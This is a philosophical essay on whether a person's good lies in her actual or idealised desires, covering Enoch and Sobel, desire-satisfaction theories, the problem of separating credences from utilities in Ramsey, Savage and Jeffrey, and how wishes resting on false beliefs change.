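The ice cream example shows that we can improve a test of someone's preferences without presupposing the result. It is less clear how far this extends, because the taster presumably wants to eat whichever flavour she will enjoy most. If so, the tasting only tells her how to get what she already wanted. Sobel replies that Enoch cannot rely on this worry, because Enoch demands a special justification even for counting intrinsic desires and leaving out instrumental ones. That may be a fair reply to Enoch, but another critic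 could accept that information should guide our choice of means and still ask why it should be allowed to change what a person wants for its own sake.

Enoch was not persuaded, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He begins by observing that philosophers who ground value in our responses usually privilege some of our actual responses over others. Desires that fit their objects accurately are one natural group, but so are strong desires and long-standing ones. Sobel's reply therefore raises the question of why accuracy should be what gives a desire authority over someone's good.

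In *How to be a Subjectivist*, Sobel (2017) in effect answers that idealised desires count for more when the procedure that produces them helps to reveal what the person really cares about. He separates *substantive* idealisation, which requires a person to want what is worth wanting, from *procedural* idealisation, which doesn't rule out any particular object in advance. A subjectivist may use only the procedural sort, but a procedure can still be arbitrary. A theorist could privilege the desires that a person has on Tuesdays, while wearing a hat, or on heroin, without ruling out any object in advance. Tasting the ice cream seems to help reveal what the person really cares about, whereas putting on a hat does not.

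Jian (2020), in *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire*, argues that even the modest demand for accuracy assumes more than subjectivists admit. The philosophers he calls orthodox Humeans hold that reason places no constraints on what we should desire, and also that misinformed desires give us no reasons. Jian thinks these claims are in tension, because rejecting a misinformed desire relies on a principle about which desires are feasible, and that principle already restricts what people may sensibly want. If he is right, the line between procedural and substantive idealisation is not as sharp as Sobel needs it to be. Still, this restriction falls far short of requiring people to want friendship or knowledge.

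### Whether an unfamiliar good is an alien one

Enoch's fourth step is that subjectivists have a reason to start from actual wishes. He cites Railton's remark that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that this good might fail to engage him. Enoch takes the remark to be about the actual person, and a good that engages only his idealised counterpart seems alien to him.

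Railton's sentence includes the qualification that a person's good must engage him at least if he were rational and aware, and Sobel thinks this is right. If someone has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would like it, then it already suits him, and he has no reason to feel that it is foreign to him. Travellers ask local people where to eat, and a traveller would be very odd to refuse because the resulting desires would not be his own. Sobel also notes that people can feel alienated from desires they do have. A man who hates his craving for gambling will not feel closer to his good if we count the craving as part of it. Since Enoch's default position gives authority to every actual desire, including those the person disowns, it doesn't secure the connection between a person and his good that was supposed to recommend it.

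Sobel is persuasive about ice cream, where the informed person differs from the actual one only in having tasted a spoonful. Railton's adviser differs far more, having complete knowledge of the laws of nature and unlimited powers of imagination. The traveller who trusts a local's advice about restaurants might reasonably hesitate if the local were that different from her. So Sobel's examples show that some hypothetical wishes are close enough to a person to count as hers, but they leave open how much the informed person can differ from the actual one before her wishes no longer count.

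Both sides also appeal to the idea that a person's good must "fit" her or "resonate" with her, but Königs (2022) argues in *Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?* that nobody has stated this idea satisfactorily. If he is right, we cannot use it to decide whether to start with actual wishes or informed ones. Sobel has since relied on a narrower claim, which he calls the *Minimal Resonance Constraint*. In matters of mere taste, such as pyjamas or music, an option benefits someone only if she would in some sense like it, at least if she were rational and aware. This is hard to deny, but choosing between a monastery and a garden is not a matter of mere taste.

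Dale Dorsey, in *Idealization and the Heart of Subjectivism* (2017), argues that Enoch and his opponents both overlook the quite different roles that idealisation can play in a subjectivist theory. Dorsey thinks the central idea of subjectivism requires us to idealise a person's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists do. We might idealise to replace a person's attitudes with better-informed ones, or to find out what her own attitudes are, as when someone sobers up before deciding whether he loves his wife. The distinction is useful because Enoch's question about why the idealised attitudes should count is much harder to answer in the first case than in the second.

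### Doing without idealisation

Some philosophers think subjectivists would do better not to idealise. Mark Murphy argued in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (1999) that appeals to what people would want with better information face serious objections, and that we never had adequate reason to make them. Eden Lin reached a similar conclusion in *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019). Heathwood's *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019) also counts only the desires people actually have.

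These philosophers need to explain the cases that made idealising attractive. The petrol case gives them little trouble, since they can choose to count only intrinsic desires. Donald Hubin takes this approach to desires generally. In his view, someone's disappointment on getting what she thought she wanted is a sign that she never intrinsically desired it. Enoch asks why only intrinsic desires should count. One answer is that a person who wants the contents of the glass only because she wants gin seems to lose nothing that matters to her if she gets the gin some other way.

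Heathwood has his own doubts about the restriction. He imagines a father who very much wants to see A's on his son's report card. Getting his wish seems good for the father, even though he may want the A's only as a means to something else. Heathwood prefers to distinguish two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, a person wants something if he is disposed to try to get it. In a more robust sense, he wants it if it genuinely appeals to him, and only desires in this sense affect his well-being. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man whose strange state makes him turn on any radio he sees. The man sees nothing appealing about a radio being on, so on Heathwood's theory, turning one on does him no good.

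Heathwood applies the distinction to a case in which a person really is misinformed. A smoker resolves to quit because he fears cancer. He craves cigarettes for a month and resists every time, then dies of an unrelated brain aneurysm. Since smoking would have harmed him only decades later, he would have been better off if he had smoked. An idealiser can explain this by saying that the man would not have wanted to abstain if he had known he had a month to live. Heathwood's explanation is that the cigarettes appealed to the man, whereas abstaining never did. Both explanations imply that he would have been better off smoking, so the case gives us no reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones.

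### The pineapple

Sobel's untasted pineapple is a harder case, because the actual person lacks a desire for something he would love, rather than having a mistaken desire. If he has a standing desire for enjoyable tastes, his actual intrinsic desires favour the pineapple, just as a desire for gin favours the bottle on the shelf. But suppose he has no such general desire and wants only the particular foods he knows. Eating some pineapple still seems good for him, though none of his present desires favours it, so present intrinsic desires are not enough to explain what is good for him.

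A desire theory can also count the desires a person will have later. Heathwood does this in response to a different problem, in which a man heroically diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five people. The man did what he most wanted to do, but it was obviously not what was best for him. Heathwood suggests that the best outcome for someone is the one with the greatest balance of satisfied over frustrated desires across his whole life, and the man who dies on the track loses all the desires he would have gone on to satisfy. The same reasoning applies to Sobel and pineapple. If Sobel eats it, he will very much like and want what he is eating, so the life with pineapple contains an extra satisfied desire, even if he knew nothing about pineapple beforehand.

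If the man never tries pineapple, these desires are just as hypothetical as informed ones. But any theory has to consider what would happen in order to compare two lives. A hedonist must ask how much pleasure the pineapple *would* give. The conditions also differ, since Heathwood asks what the man would want if he were eating pineapple, while an idealiser asks what he would want if he knew what eating it was like.

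Derek Parfit devised a case that challenges adding up satisfied desires in this way. Someone injects you with an addictive drug, and you then wake every morning with a strong desire for another injection. You always have plenty of the drug, and neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. If each morning's desire has a strength of 8, a year of injections adds 365 × 8 = 2,920 units of satisfied desire, but becoming an addict surely hasn't made you better off. A full-information account avoids this result, since an informed person would probably see no point in becoming addicted. Parfit himself suggests counting *global* desires, which concern a person's life as a whole. Heathwood points out that this brings back the trolley problem, because the hero may prefer, as a whole, the life that ends on the track. He thinks his own theory handles both cases, since the addict feels driven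 to take the drug but isn't attracted to it.

The theory may have more trouble with a drug that makes you love the injections. On Heathwood's view, the injections would then do you some good, which many people will find hard to accept. But the idealiser is not obviously better placed, because you will probably refuse the first injection if we inform you beforehand, yet may be delighted to go on if we inform you afterwards.

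People sometimes adapt their wishes to oppression. A woman may no longer want an education, for example, because nobody would let her have one. Idealisers often cite such cases, since she might want more if she were informed or free. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that these cases count against idealising, and that it is a mistake to erase or replace her actual attitudes. He also argues that a subjectivist who doesn't idealise can explain why her well-being should not be limited to satisfying those attitudes. A subjectivist might do this by counting her later desires, because if she went to school she might come to value a great deal that she now cares nothing about.

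The two approaches do give different answers when a person never finds out about the good in question. Suppose a woman's late father wrote poems that she never hears of. A stranger rescues them from a skip and gives them to an archive that she will never visit. She would have wanted this if she had known about the poems, but she never actually wants them to survive. The rescue may well be good for her on a full-information account, but not on a theory of actual desires. It is hard to be confident that she is any better off, so the case does not clearly favour idealising.

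### Which improvements the argument supports

If these replies work, idealisers need more than the pineapple and petrol examples, because a theory that counts actual desires across a whole life can deal with both. They still have Sobel's point that a wish is a better guide to what someone cares about when she has an accurate picture of its object. This matters most when she has to choose before experiencing it. The man who has never eaten pineapple cannot consult the desire he will have while eating it, so the best he can do is find out what it is like.

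This reason for idealising supports only some of the improvements philosophers have proposed. It supports giving a person facts about the options and enough imagination to take them in, which is nearly all Lewis asks for. It also supports removing whatever distorts her impression of an option, like the toothpaste in the tasting. It doesn't obviously support giving her every fact. Sobel notes that Williams asks only that a person have no false beliefs, and suggests that Lewis and Williams demanded less than full information because a person can get an accurate sense of an option without knowing everything. The reason only partly supports Harsanyi's requirement of a calm state of mind. Panic may make a dog look more dangerous than it is, but someone can be furious about an insult she sees accurately, and calming her down would not correct her impression of it.

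Smith's requirement that desires form a coherent and unified set needs a different defence. The woman who wants to help her sister and to see her old schoolfriend's business fail may have an accurate picture of both, even if the two desires fit together badly. Sobel mentions a second rationale that might help, which is that informed desires have authority because they are more rational. He sets it aside because he thinks most subjectivists did not have it in mind. Even if we accept it, we would still need to show that making one's intrinsic desires more coherent and unified is part of being rational.

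A better picture of the options also doesn't guarantee that a person will want sensible things. Sobel lists characters who might pass any procedural test, including Rawls's man who counts blades of grass, a person who doesn't care about his own future agony, and an anorexic with perfectly coherent desires who would rather starve than be plump enough to live. A theorist could require that people care about their own survival, but this would be substantive idealisation, which subjectivists have ruled out.

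Yudkowsky's clause about being more the person one wishes to be also changes more than what the person knows. A subjectivist can defend it by pointing to Fred's actual hope of becoming someone who hates nobody. Connie Rosati's "two-tier internalism", which Sobel prefers to Enoch's view but doesn't accept, is similar. On her view, idealised desires count if they arise under conditions that the actual person finds authoritative, at least when she is sober and aware. This gives the actual person a say in how she is improved, which partly answers the charge of alienation. But people can also be badly informed about the kind of person they wish to become, as when a shy man longs to be ruthless because he has never had to live with anyone who is.

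## Can a person's choices reveal their wishes apart from their beliefs?

The woman may drink from the glass because she is almost certain that it holds gin, or because she is less afraid of petrol than most people. If her utility for drinking petrol is −100 rather than −1,000, for example, a credence in gin of 0.95 is enough for her to drink, since (0.95 × 10) + (0.05 × −100) = 4.5. To idealise her preferences, we need to know which explanation is correct.

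Perhaps many choices together could reveal a person's wishes apart from her beliefs, though a single choice can't. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the American statistician Leonard Savage each showed how to derive both credences and utilities from a person's choices among bets. If their methods need no further assumptions, they supply the utilities that we must hold fixed when we correct her beliefs.

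### How Ramsey and Savage measure belief and desire

Richard Bradley, in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, describes the difficulty as separating what beliefs and desires each contribute to a choice. Ramsey's solution begins with an *ethically neutral* proposition, which is one the person does not care about for its own sake. Suppose she doesn't care how a coin lands. She wants a concert ticket, but she doesn't mind whether she gets it only on heads or only on tails. If she thought one side more likely, she would prefer to get the ticket on that side. Ramsey concludes that her credence in heads is 1/2.

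He can now use the coin to measure utilities. We may choose any zero and any unit, so let nothing be worth 0 and the concert 10. If she is indifferent between a restaurant meal for certain and a coin toss for the concert, the meal is worth 5. More generally, as MacBride and Marion (2019), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, explain, suppose she is indifferent between these two gambles:

> Outcome 1 on heads and outcome 4 on tails
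>
> Outcome 2 on heads and outcome 3 on tails

Then the difference in utility between outcomes 1 and 2 equals the difference between outcomes 3 and 4.

Ramsey needs these differences because a ranking of outcomes alone doesn't determine what to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker whose credence in rain is 0.6. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to him, getting wet 0, and walking dry and unencumbered 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 4. If we change the utilities to 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

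The last step is to measure other credences. Suppose the woman is indifferent between the meal for certain and a bet that gives her the concert if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. The meal is worth 5 and the concert 10, so her credence in rain must be 5/10, or 1/2.

Savage works in the opposite order. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he treats an option as a list of what the person gets in each possible state of the world. If she would rather win a prize if it rains than if there is a strike, whatever the prize is, then she thinks rain more probable than a strike. We can turn such comparisons into numbers by comparing rain with a lottery. If she prefers a bet on rain to a bet on 49 of the 100 tickets, but prefers a bet on 51 tickets to a bet on rain, her credence in rain is about 1/2. Savage proved that if a person's choices meet certain consistency conditions, exactly one set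 of credences fits them, along with utilities that are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

Both methods assume that an outcome is worth the same whichever state of the world it occurs in. Suppose the concert is outdoors and is worth only 4 to her in the rain. If her credence in rain is 1/2, the bet that gives her the concert if it rains is worth only 2, and Ramsey's calculation would give her a credence of 1/5. Savage can detect this mistake because his conditions require her to rank any two prizes in the same order in every state, and she prefers the concert to the meal when it is dry but the meal when it is wet. We could then treat a dry concert and a wet concert as different outcomes.

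### Two readings of the same choices

A less obvious case causes more trouble. Suppose the woman runs a market stall and sells little on wet days, so any prize may matter more to her when it rains. She still prefers a large prize to a small one whatever the weather, so Savage has no reversal to detect.

On a first reading of her choices, her credence is 1/2 in rain and 1/2 in a dry day, and a prize is worth the same to her in both. On a second reading, her credence is 1/4 in rain and 3/4 in a dry day, but every prize is worth twice as much to her in the rain, and two thirds as much on a dry day, as it is on the first reading. For an option that gives her something worth *r* if it rains and *d* if it is dry, the expected utilities are:

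> First reading: (1/2 × r) + (1/2 × d)
>
> Second reading: (1/4 × 2r) + (3/4 × 2/3 × d) = (1/2 × r) + (1/2 × d)

The two are equal for every option, so she makes the same choices on both readings, however many bets we offer her. Her choices also stay the same if we replace her credences with any others that give every state some probability, as long as we multiply the utilities in each state by her old credence in it divided by the new one (Baccelli 2019, *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*). Her choices fix her credences and utilities only in combination, so they don't make the first reading correct. Savage gets a unique set of credences only by stipulating that utilities don't vary with the state.

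An example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, which Baccelli repeats, weakens the argument that the first reading is the natural one because it has no multipliers. Suppose that a pound will buy one euro if the government survives and half a euro if it falls. If we assume that a pound is worth the same to a trader in both cases, her bets in pounds suggest that she thinks the two outcomes equally likely. But a euro will be worth one pound if the government survives and two if it falls, so she finds a one-euro bet on its fall twice as attractive as a one-euro bet on its survival. If we assume instead that a euro is worth the same to her in both cases, her credence in the fall must be 2/3. Each assumption looks natural to someone who thinks in the currency it concerns.

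Ramsey's ethically neutral propositions don't solve the problem either. The woman may not mind whether it rains but still care more about winning prizes when it does. Baccelli concludes that Ramsey's method works only if we also assume that utilities do not depend on the state, and that this assumption is not about behaviour.

### Replacing her beliefs with an expert's

Which reading is correct makes no difference while we are only predicting the stallholder's choices, but it matters when we try to improve her beliefs. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6, and we want to know what the stallholder would choose if she had his credences. We offer her a small prize if it rains or a large prize if it is dry, worth 1 and 2 respectively on the first reading. On that reading, the expected utilities are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for rain and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for dry, so she should bet on a dry day.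 The second reading multiplies the prize's value by 2 if it rains and by 2/3 if it is dry. The expected utilities are then 0.6 × 2 × 1 = 1.2 and 0.4 × 2/3 × 2 ≈ 0.53, so she should bet on rain.

Suppose instead she gets some evidence. Her barometer falls before 60% of wet days and 40% of dry ones, she knows this on both readings, and it has fallen this evening. On the first reading, her credence in rain rises from 1/2 to 0.6, the forecaster's figure. On the second, it rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because (1/4 × 0.6) / [(1/4 × 0.6) + (3/4 × 0.4)] = 0.15/0.45. On this second reading, the bet on rain is worth 1/3 × 2 × 1 = 0.67 and the bet on a dry day is worth 2/3 × 2/3 × 2 = 0.89. She bets on a dry day on both readings.

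| Beliefs used | First reading: bet on rain, bet on dry | Second reading: bet on rain, bet on dry |
|---|---|---|
| Her own | 0.5, **1** | 0.5, **1** |
| Her own, after the barometer falls | 0.6, **0.8** | 0.67, **0.89** |
| The forecaster's | 0.6, **0.8** | **1.2**, 0.53 |
| Certainty that it will rain | **1**, 0 | **2**, 0 |
| Certainty that it will be dry | 0, **2** | 0, **1.33** |

Both readings imply the same choices after she learns from evidence, because the evidence changes both sets of credences in the same proportions, so the high utilities in the rain still make up for the low credence in it. They also imply the same choice if she learns for certain what the weather will be, since multiplying every utility in a state by the same positive number doesn't change which option is best there. They differ only when we replace her credences with someone else's but keep her utilities, because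 the second reading's high utilities in the rain are then no longer paired with the low credence they made up for.

This suggests that some ways of idealising are safer than others. Full-information accounts avoid the difficulty, at least where there is a fact to know, because a person who knows everything relevant knows what the weather will be. The difficulty remains for an economist who estimates people's utilities from their insurance policies and then works out what they would buy if they accepted the official figures for flood risk. Most practical attempts to act on idealised preferences face the same problem, since nobody can supply full information.

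Choices made with certainty about the state also leave some comparisons open. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) concerns utilities that depend partly on what would have happened to someone under a different decision. It proves that choices between options within a single state reveal nothing definite about probabilities, and that utilities could be adjusted by an amount that can differ between kinds of people without changing those choices. So we might learn which treatment each of two patients would choose if informed, without learning who would gain more.

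### Jeffrey and Bolker

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, a person assigns every proposition a credence and a *desirability*, which measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. Unlike Savage's theory, it does not divide states from outcomes. The desirability of "it rains", for example, is the average desirability of all the ways it could rain, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the foundations of Jeffrey's theory. His paper *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) sets out when suitable credences and desirabilities exist and how far they are unique.

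They are less unique than Savage's. Let P(A) be a person's credence in a proposition A and V(A) its desirability, and give the value 0 to a proposition that is bound to be true. Then the following pair fits her preferences equally well:

> P′(A) = P(A) × [1 + cV(A)]
>
> V′(A) = V(A) / [1 + cV(A)]

Here *c* can be any number that keeps 1 + cV(A) above zero for every proposition *A*. Suppose her credence is 1/2 in rain, with desirability −1, and 1/2 in a dry day, with desirability 1. If *c* is 1/2, her credence in rain becomes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and its desirability becomes −1 / (1/2) = −2. Her credence in a dry day becomes 3/4 and its desirability becomes 2/3.

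These numbers are the same as the stallholder's, but in her case we multiplied the utility of everything that might happen in the rain by 2, while in Jeffrey's theory the multiplier depends on how much the person would like the proposition to be true. Her preferences are compatible with both the first description, on which she is even-handed, and the second, on which she is an optimist who expects good things but enjoys them less and minds bad things more.

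The alternatives disappear if her desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because 1 + cV(A) then stays positive only when *c* is zero. If they have either limit, her preferences may not even determine which of two propositions she thinks more probable. This is because, in Jeffrey's framework, two different sets of credences never rank all propositions in the same order of probability, a result cited by Steele and Stefánsson (2020) in *Notes to Decision Theory*.

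Bradley, in *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), treats this as a formal statement of a familiar difficulty, that people's behaviour does not settle which beliefs and desires we can attribute to them. He looks for a solution in people's attitudes to conditional information, such as how much they would want something if a certain condition held.

### Goals and mistakes

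Ramsey, Savage and Jeffrey assume that people choose the option that best serves their wishes, given their beliefs. But people also forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation, and a theory of idealised preferences has to separate those failings from what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether we could do this by observing behaviour. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program is designed to infer what a person wants from what she does.

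Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) describe a person with a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and other shortcomings. Her *policy* is what she would do in every situation, and they assume that the observer knows it perfectly. Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is.

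Suppose a woman drinks a glass of petrol. She may have wanted gin and mistaken the petrol for it. But she may also have wanted nothing at all and drunk it anyway. She may be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does at every moment. Or she may want to avoid everything she does, and be so perverse that she always chooses what she wants least.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't eliminate the last three, which most people would dismiss as contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of the woman's behaviour must contain enough information to generate that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the policy itself. The strange explanations are hardly longer than that. "She wants whatever she does" adds almost nothing to a list of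 what she does. Reversing both her goals and her way of pursuing them in a sensible explanation adds little more than two minus signs.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. The proofs therefore apply only to languages that meet the mild requirement of expressing a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or picking the highest number from a list.

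Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are considerably more complex than the strange ones. One of their reasons is that a sensible explanation needs so much detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people disagree about which choices are rational. Even if the conjecture is false, a sensible explanation will be about as simple as its reversal, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether a person wants a thing or wants to avoid it.

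In ordinary life, we work out what other people want fairly well, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. We cannot learn these assumptions from observing behaviour alone. They think a few of them might be enough, with plenty of data, to work out the rest. If they are right, we can still find out what someone would want without her mistakes, but our answer will depend partly on our view of what a mistake is.

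### The inner rational agent

Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to advise people who choose inconsistently. Imagine a diner who takes whichever comes first on the counter, cake or fruit. Her choices don't reveal a stable preference, so an economist who wants to satisfy her preferences doesn't know which to satisfy. Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Critics call this *preference purification*.

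Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that preference purification relies on an implausible picture of human beings. On this picture, a rational agent with consistent preferences is trapped inside a psychological shell, which distorts her wishes as they turn into actions. If this were accurate, we could remove the distortions and find out what the agent inside wants. But psychologists explain how people choose by studying the processes in the supposed shell, and there need not be a rational agent inside it. A diner, for example, may find cake more appealing when she sees it first. She has not miscalculated or misunderstood anything, so correct reasoning might not give her a fixed preference between cake and the alternative.

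Infante and colleagues also object that economists have little evidence for their claims about purified preferences, and they prefer policies that make it easier for people to choose for themselves. The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned these criticisms, and *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) replied to him.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by distinguishing *procedural rationality*, which is reasoning well, from *structural rationality*, which is having attitudes that fit together. Beck argues that we can understand the diner's purified preferences through the standards of structural rationality, which apply to her attitudes whether or not anything inside her already meets them. If we instead understand them as the preferences she would reach by reasoning well, we seem to need an inner reasoner to reach them.

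This avoids assuming a trapped inner agent, but we may still not know what to serve for lunch. The diner's preferences would be consistent whether she always preferred cake or always preferred fruit. Purification is most plausible when a person has made an error she would recognise herself, such as picking up a carton of salt thinking it is sugar. We can say that she wanted sugar without a theory of an inner agent.

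### What else could separate them

Some economists hold that if two descriptions of a person predict the same choices, there is no further question of which is correct. On that view, it makes no sense to ask whether the stallholder is less confident of rain or cares more about prizes when it rains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists reject this view and take a preference to be a judgement that explains a person's choices, not just a pattern in them. Edward Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, likewise argues that descriptions which yield the same preferences can differ psychologically. If so, one reading of the stallholder may well be true, and we need evidence other than her bets to find out which.

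We could ask her. If she says that she thinks rain and a dry day equally likely, and we believe her, the second reading is false. She needn't give exact numbers. According to the result that Steele and Stefánsson cite, we could fix all her credences in Jeffrey's theory if she could say which of any two propositions she thinks more probable. Economists have traditionally been wary of verbal reports, since people face no penalty for careless or dishonest answers. They sometimes pay people for accuracy, but this turns the answer into another bet. If money matters more to the stallholder in the rain, she has a reason to overstate the probability of rain.

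We could also ask the stallholder about choices she will never face. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed using people's rankings of imaginary lotteries whose outcomes pair a prize with a state, such as winning £10 on a wet day. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), a system they devised with Karl Vind does not guarantee unique credences, because it depends on an arbitrarily chosen probability, but one they designed without him does guarantee them. Because the stallholder cannot choose the weather, her answers would be closer to testimony than to choices.

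Much of this testimony comes from introspection. The stallholder can ask herself whether winning £10 would please her more on a wet day. She probably has a good idea of the answer, because she knows what it is like to go home with an empty cash box. She may find it harder to say whether the prize matters exactly twice as much, and given the forecaster's figures, her choice could go either way depending on how much more it matters. On the first reading's scale, the bet on rain is worth 0.6 and the other bet 0.8, so the bet on rain is better only if prizes matter to her over a third more in the rain than on dry days.

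Brain data would avoid these problems only if we knew which signals measure wanting. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that the neurons respond more strongly to a cue when the reward it predicts is more probable or larger. A stronger response could therefore mean that the monkey expects the reward more confidently or that it wants the reward more. Other signals may separate the two better, but to identify them, researchers need cases in which they already know what the subject believes and wants. They will probably rely on testimony or on assumptions about rationality to establish that.

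Choices themselves reveal more if the person can influence which state occurs. Suppose a learner driver can choose between two equally convenient examiners. Her credence in passing is 1/2 with the strict one and 3/4 with the lenient one. We can try to reinterpret her as we did the stallholder, so that prizes matter twice as much if she passes and two thirds as much if she fails. To keep her choices the same, we must divide her credences by these multipliers. For the strict examiner, this gives 1/4 and 3/4, which add up to 1. For the lenient examiner, it gives 3/8 and 3/8, which don't, so the reinterpretation fails. Baccelli proves that this method works in general if the person can vary the probabilities in enough independent ways. He assumes that exerting this influence has no downside for her, and that how much a prize matters in a given state doesn't depend on which option she took. The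 method doesn't help with the stallholder, who can't influence the rain.

Baccelli's proof also implies that we can sometimes recover the beliefs of a person who has no influence over events, if she does not maximise expected utility but judges each option by the most pessimistic of several sets of credences she considers reasonable. This is possible because different options make her use different credences, as the examiners did. It would be strange if we could find out what people believe only when they depart from the standard theory of rational choice. Baccelli also warns that such measurements may mix a person's beliefs with her dislike of uncertainty.

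Most economists who estimate utilities from choices add assumptions about belief. A common one is *rational expectations*, the assumption that people's beliefs match the actual frequencies of events. The proofs in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) rely on it. Under this assumption, once we have observed how often one situation leads to another, we know what people expect and can use their choices to study their utilities and impatience. This may be reasonable for commuters who have taken the same train for years, but it doesn't help us idealise preferences, because it assumes that people have no false beliefs to correct.

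Other recent results allow for mistaken beliefs. *Rational inattention* models assume that gathering information has a cost, so people decide how carefully to look before they choose. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) proves that, in a simplified version without hidden differences between people, choices identify one part of utility and the cost of attention, even if people start with incorrect beliefs that the economist doesn't know. Without knowing those beliefs, the economist can recover only some features of the other part of utility, but if they can identify all of it, they can recover the beliefs too.

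Another result, in *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), uses how often a person chooses a bet over various fixed payoffs after receiving information. If she takes the bet whenever the news is good enough, these frequencies reveal how her beliefs vary after she gets the news. The model uses a single scale of utility for all states, so it rules out the stallholder's second reading from the start.

Even when wishes and beliefs can be separated in principle, the choice data may be too weak to separate them. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) presents a statistical method and illustrates it with choices made by language models. Choices under uncertainty gave clear evidence of how closely the chooser followed expected utility, but little information for separating beliefs from utilities, because a change in one could nearly offset a change in the other. The paper describes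 this as a practical difficulty and does not claim that separation is impossible.

We would get the best evidence about the stallholder by letting her talk to the forecaster. If she accepts his figure of 0.6 and tells us so, her next bet will show whether prizes matter enough to her in the rain to change her choice. We could not have predicted that bet from her earlier ones. We must still take her word that she has accepted the figure, and assume that the conversation changed only her beliefs.

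## What becomes of a wish that rests on a false belief?

If the stallholder accepts the forecaster's figure, she may switch to the other bet, but she still wants to win. The man who wants to be a priest because he thinks God has called him, however, may have no clear wish left if he loses that belief. What happens to a wish depends on how it was connected to the belief, and there are at least four possibilities.

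### Four connections

In the simplest case, a person wants one thing as a means to another. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants box A only because he thinks it holds a diamond. Once he learns that the diamond is in box B, he wants box B instead, but he still wants the diamond.

A wish can also depend on a condition. Suppose a woman wants to go to a party if her friend goes. She believes her friend is going, so she says that she wants to go. But her friend is ill. If the woman stays at home, none of her wishes goes unfulfilled, because she never wanted to go without her friend. If she had wanted to go *in order to* see her friend, she would still want to see her, and might visit her instead. She would say "I want to go to the party" in either case, so we can't tell from her words alone what should replace the mistaken wish.

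The false belief may also be about the object of the wish. A religious believer wants to do God's will. If there is no God, God's will doesn't exist, and nothing he does could carry it out. Unlike Fred, he can't look for a better way to get what he wants.

Finally, a wish may have a false belief in its history. Suppose a boy's parents tell him that people who work with their hands have failed at something cleverer. He comes to want an office job, at first because of what his parents said and later for its own sake. By thirty he has met enough clever carpenters to know that his parents were wrong, but he still wants to work in an office. Telling him the truth won't change what he wants, because he already knows it.

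Richard Brandt was suspicious of desires that people acquired through false teaching, but his test of whether a desire is irrational is whether it would fade under cognitive psychotherapy, his procedure of repeatedly and vividly bringing the facts to mind. If the man pictures the clever carpenters often enough and still wants an office job, Brandt counts the desire as rational despite its origin.

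A stricter rule would remove every desire that a person would not have had without some false belief. This seems to remove too much. Suppose a man took up the violin as a child because he wrongly believed that his grandfather had played it. He has now played for forty years and loves it. It would be absurd to conclude from this mistake that playing is not good for him. So Brandt seems right to ask how a desire now responds to the facts.

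### A believer without God

Suppose there is no God. A man wants above all to do God's will. He believes God wants him to give a tenth of his income to the poor, to go to church on Sundays, and to stay in a marriage that has made him and his wife miserable for years. He also enjoys the singing and feels some pity for the poor. We could use at least three rules to work out what he would want without the false belief.

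The first rule is to delete the wish to do God's will and leave everything else unchanged. The man would then want to leave his wife. He would go to church when he felt like singing and give the poor whatever pity moved him to give, probably much less than a tenth.

Deleting a wish that rests on a false belief can change a person's life completely, even though it seems the most cautious rule because it adds nothing to what he wants. A commenter on *Ontological crisis in humans*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, imagines someone who ranks avoiding God's displeasure above everything else. His other preferences matter only when that one doesn't decide the question. If we delete that preference, the ones that used to break ties now decide everything. He may have given very little thought to some of these, such as his own comfort, because he never expected them to determine how he lived.

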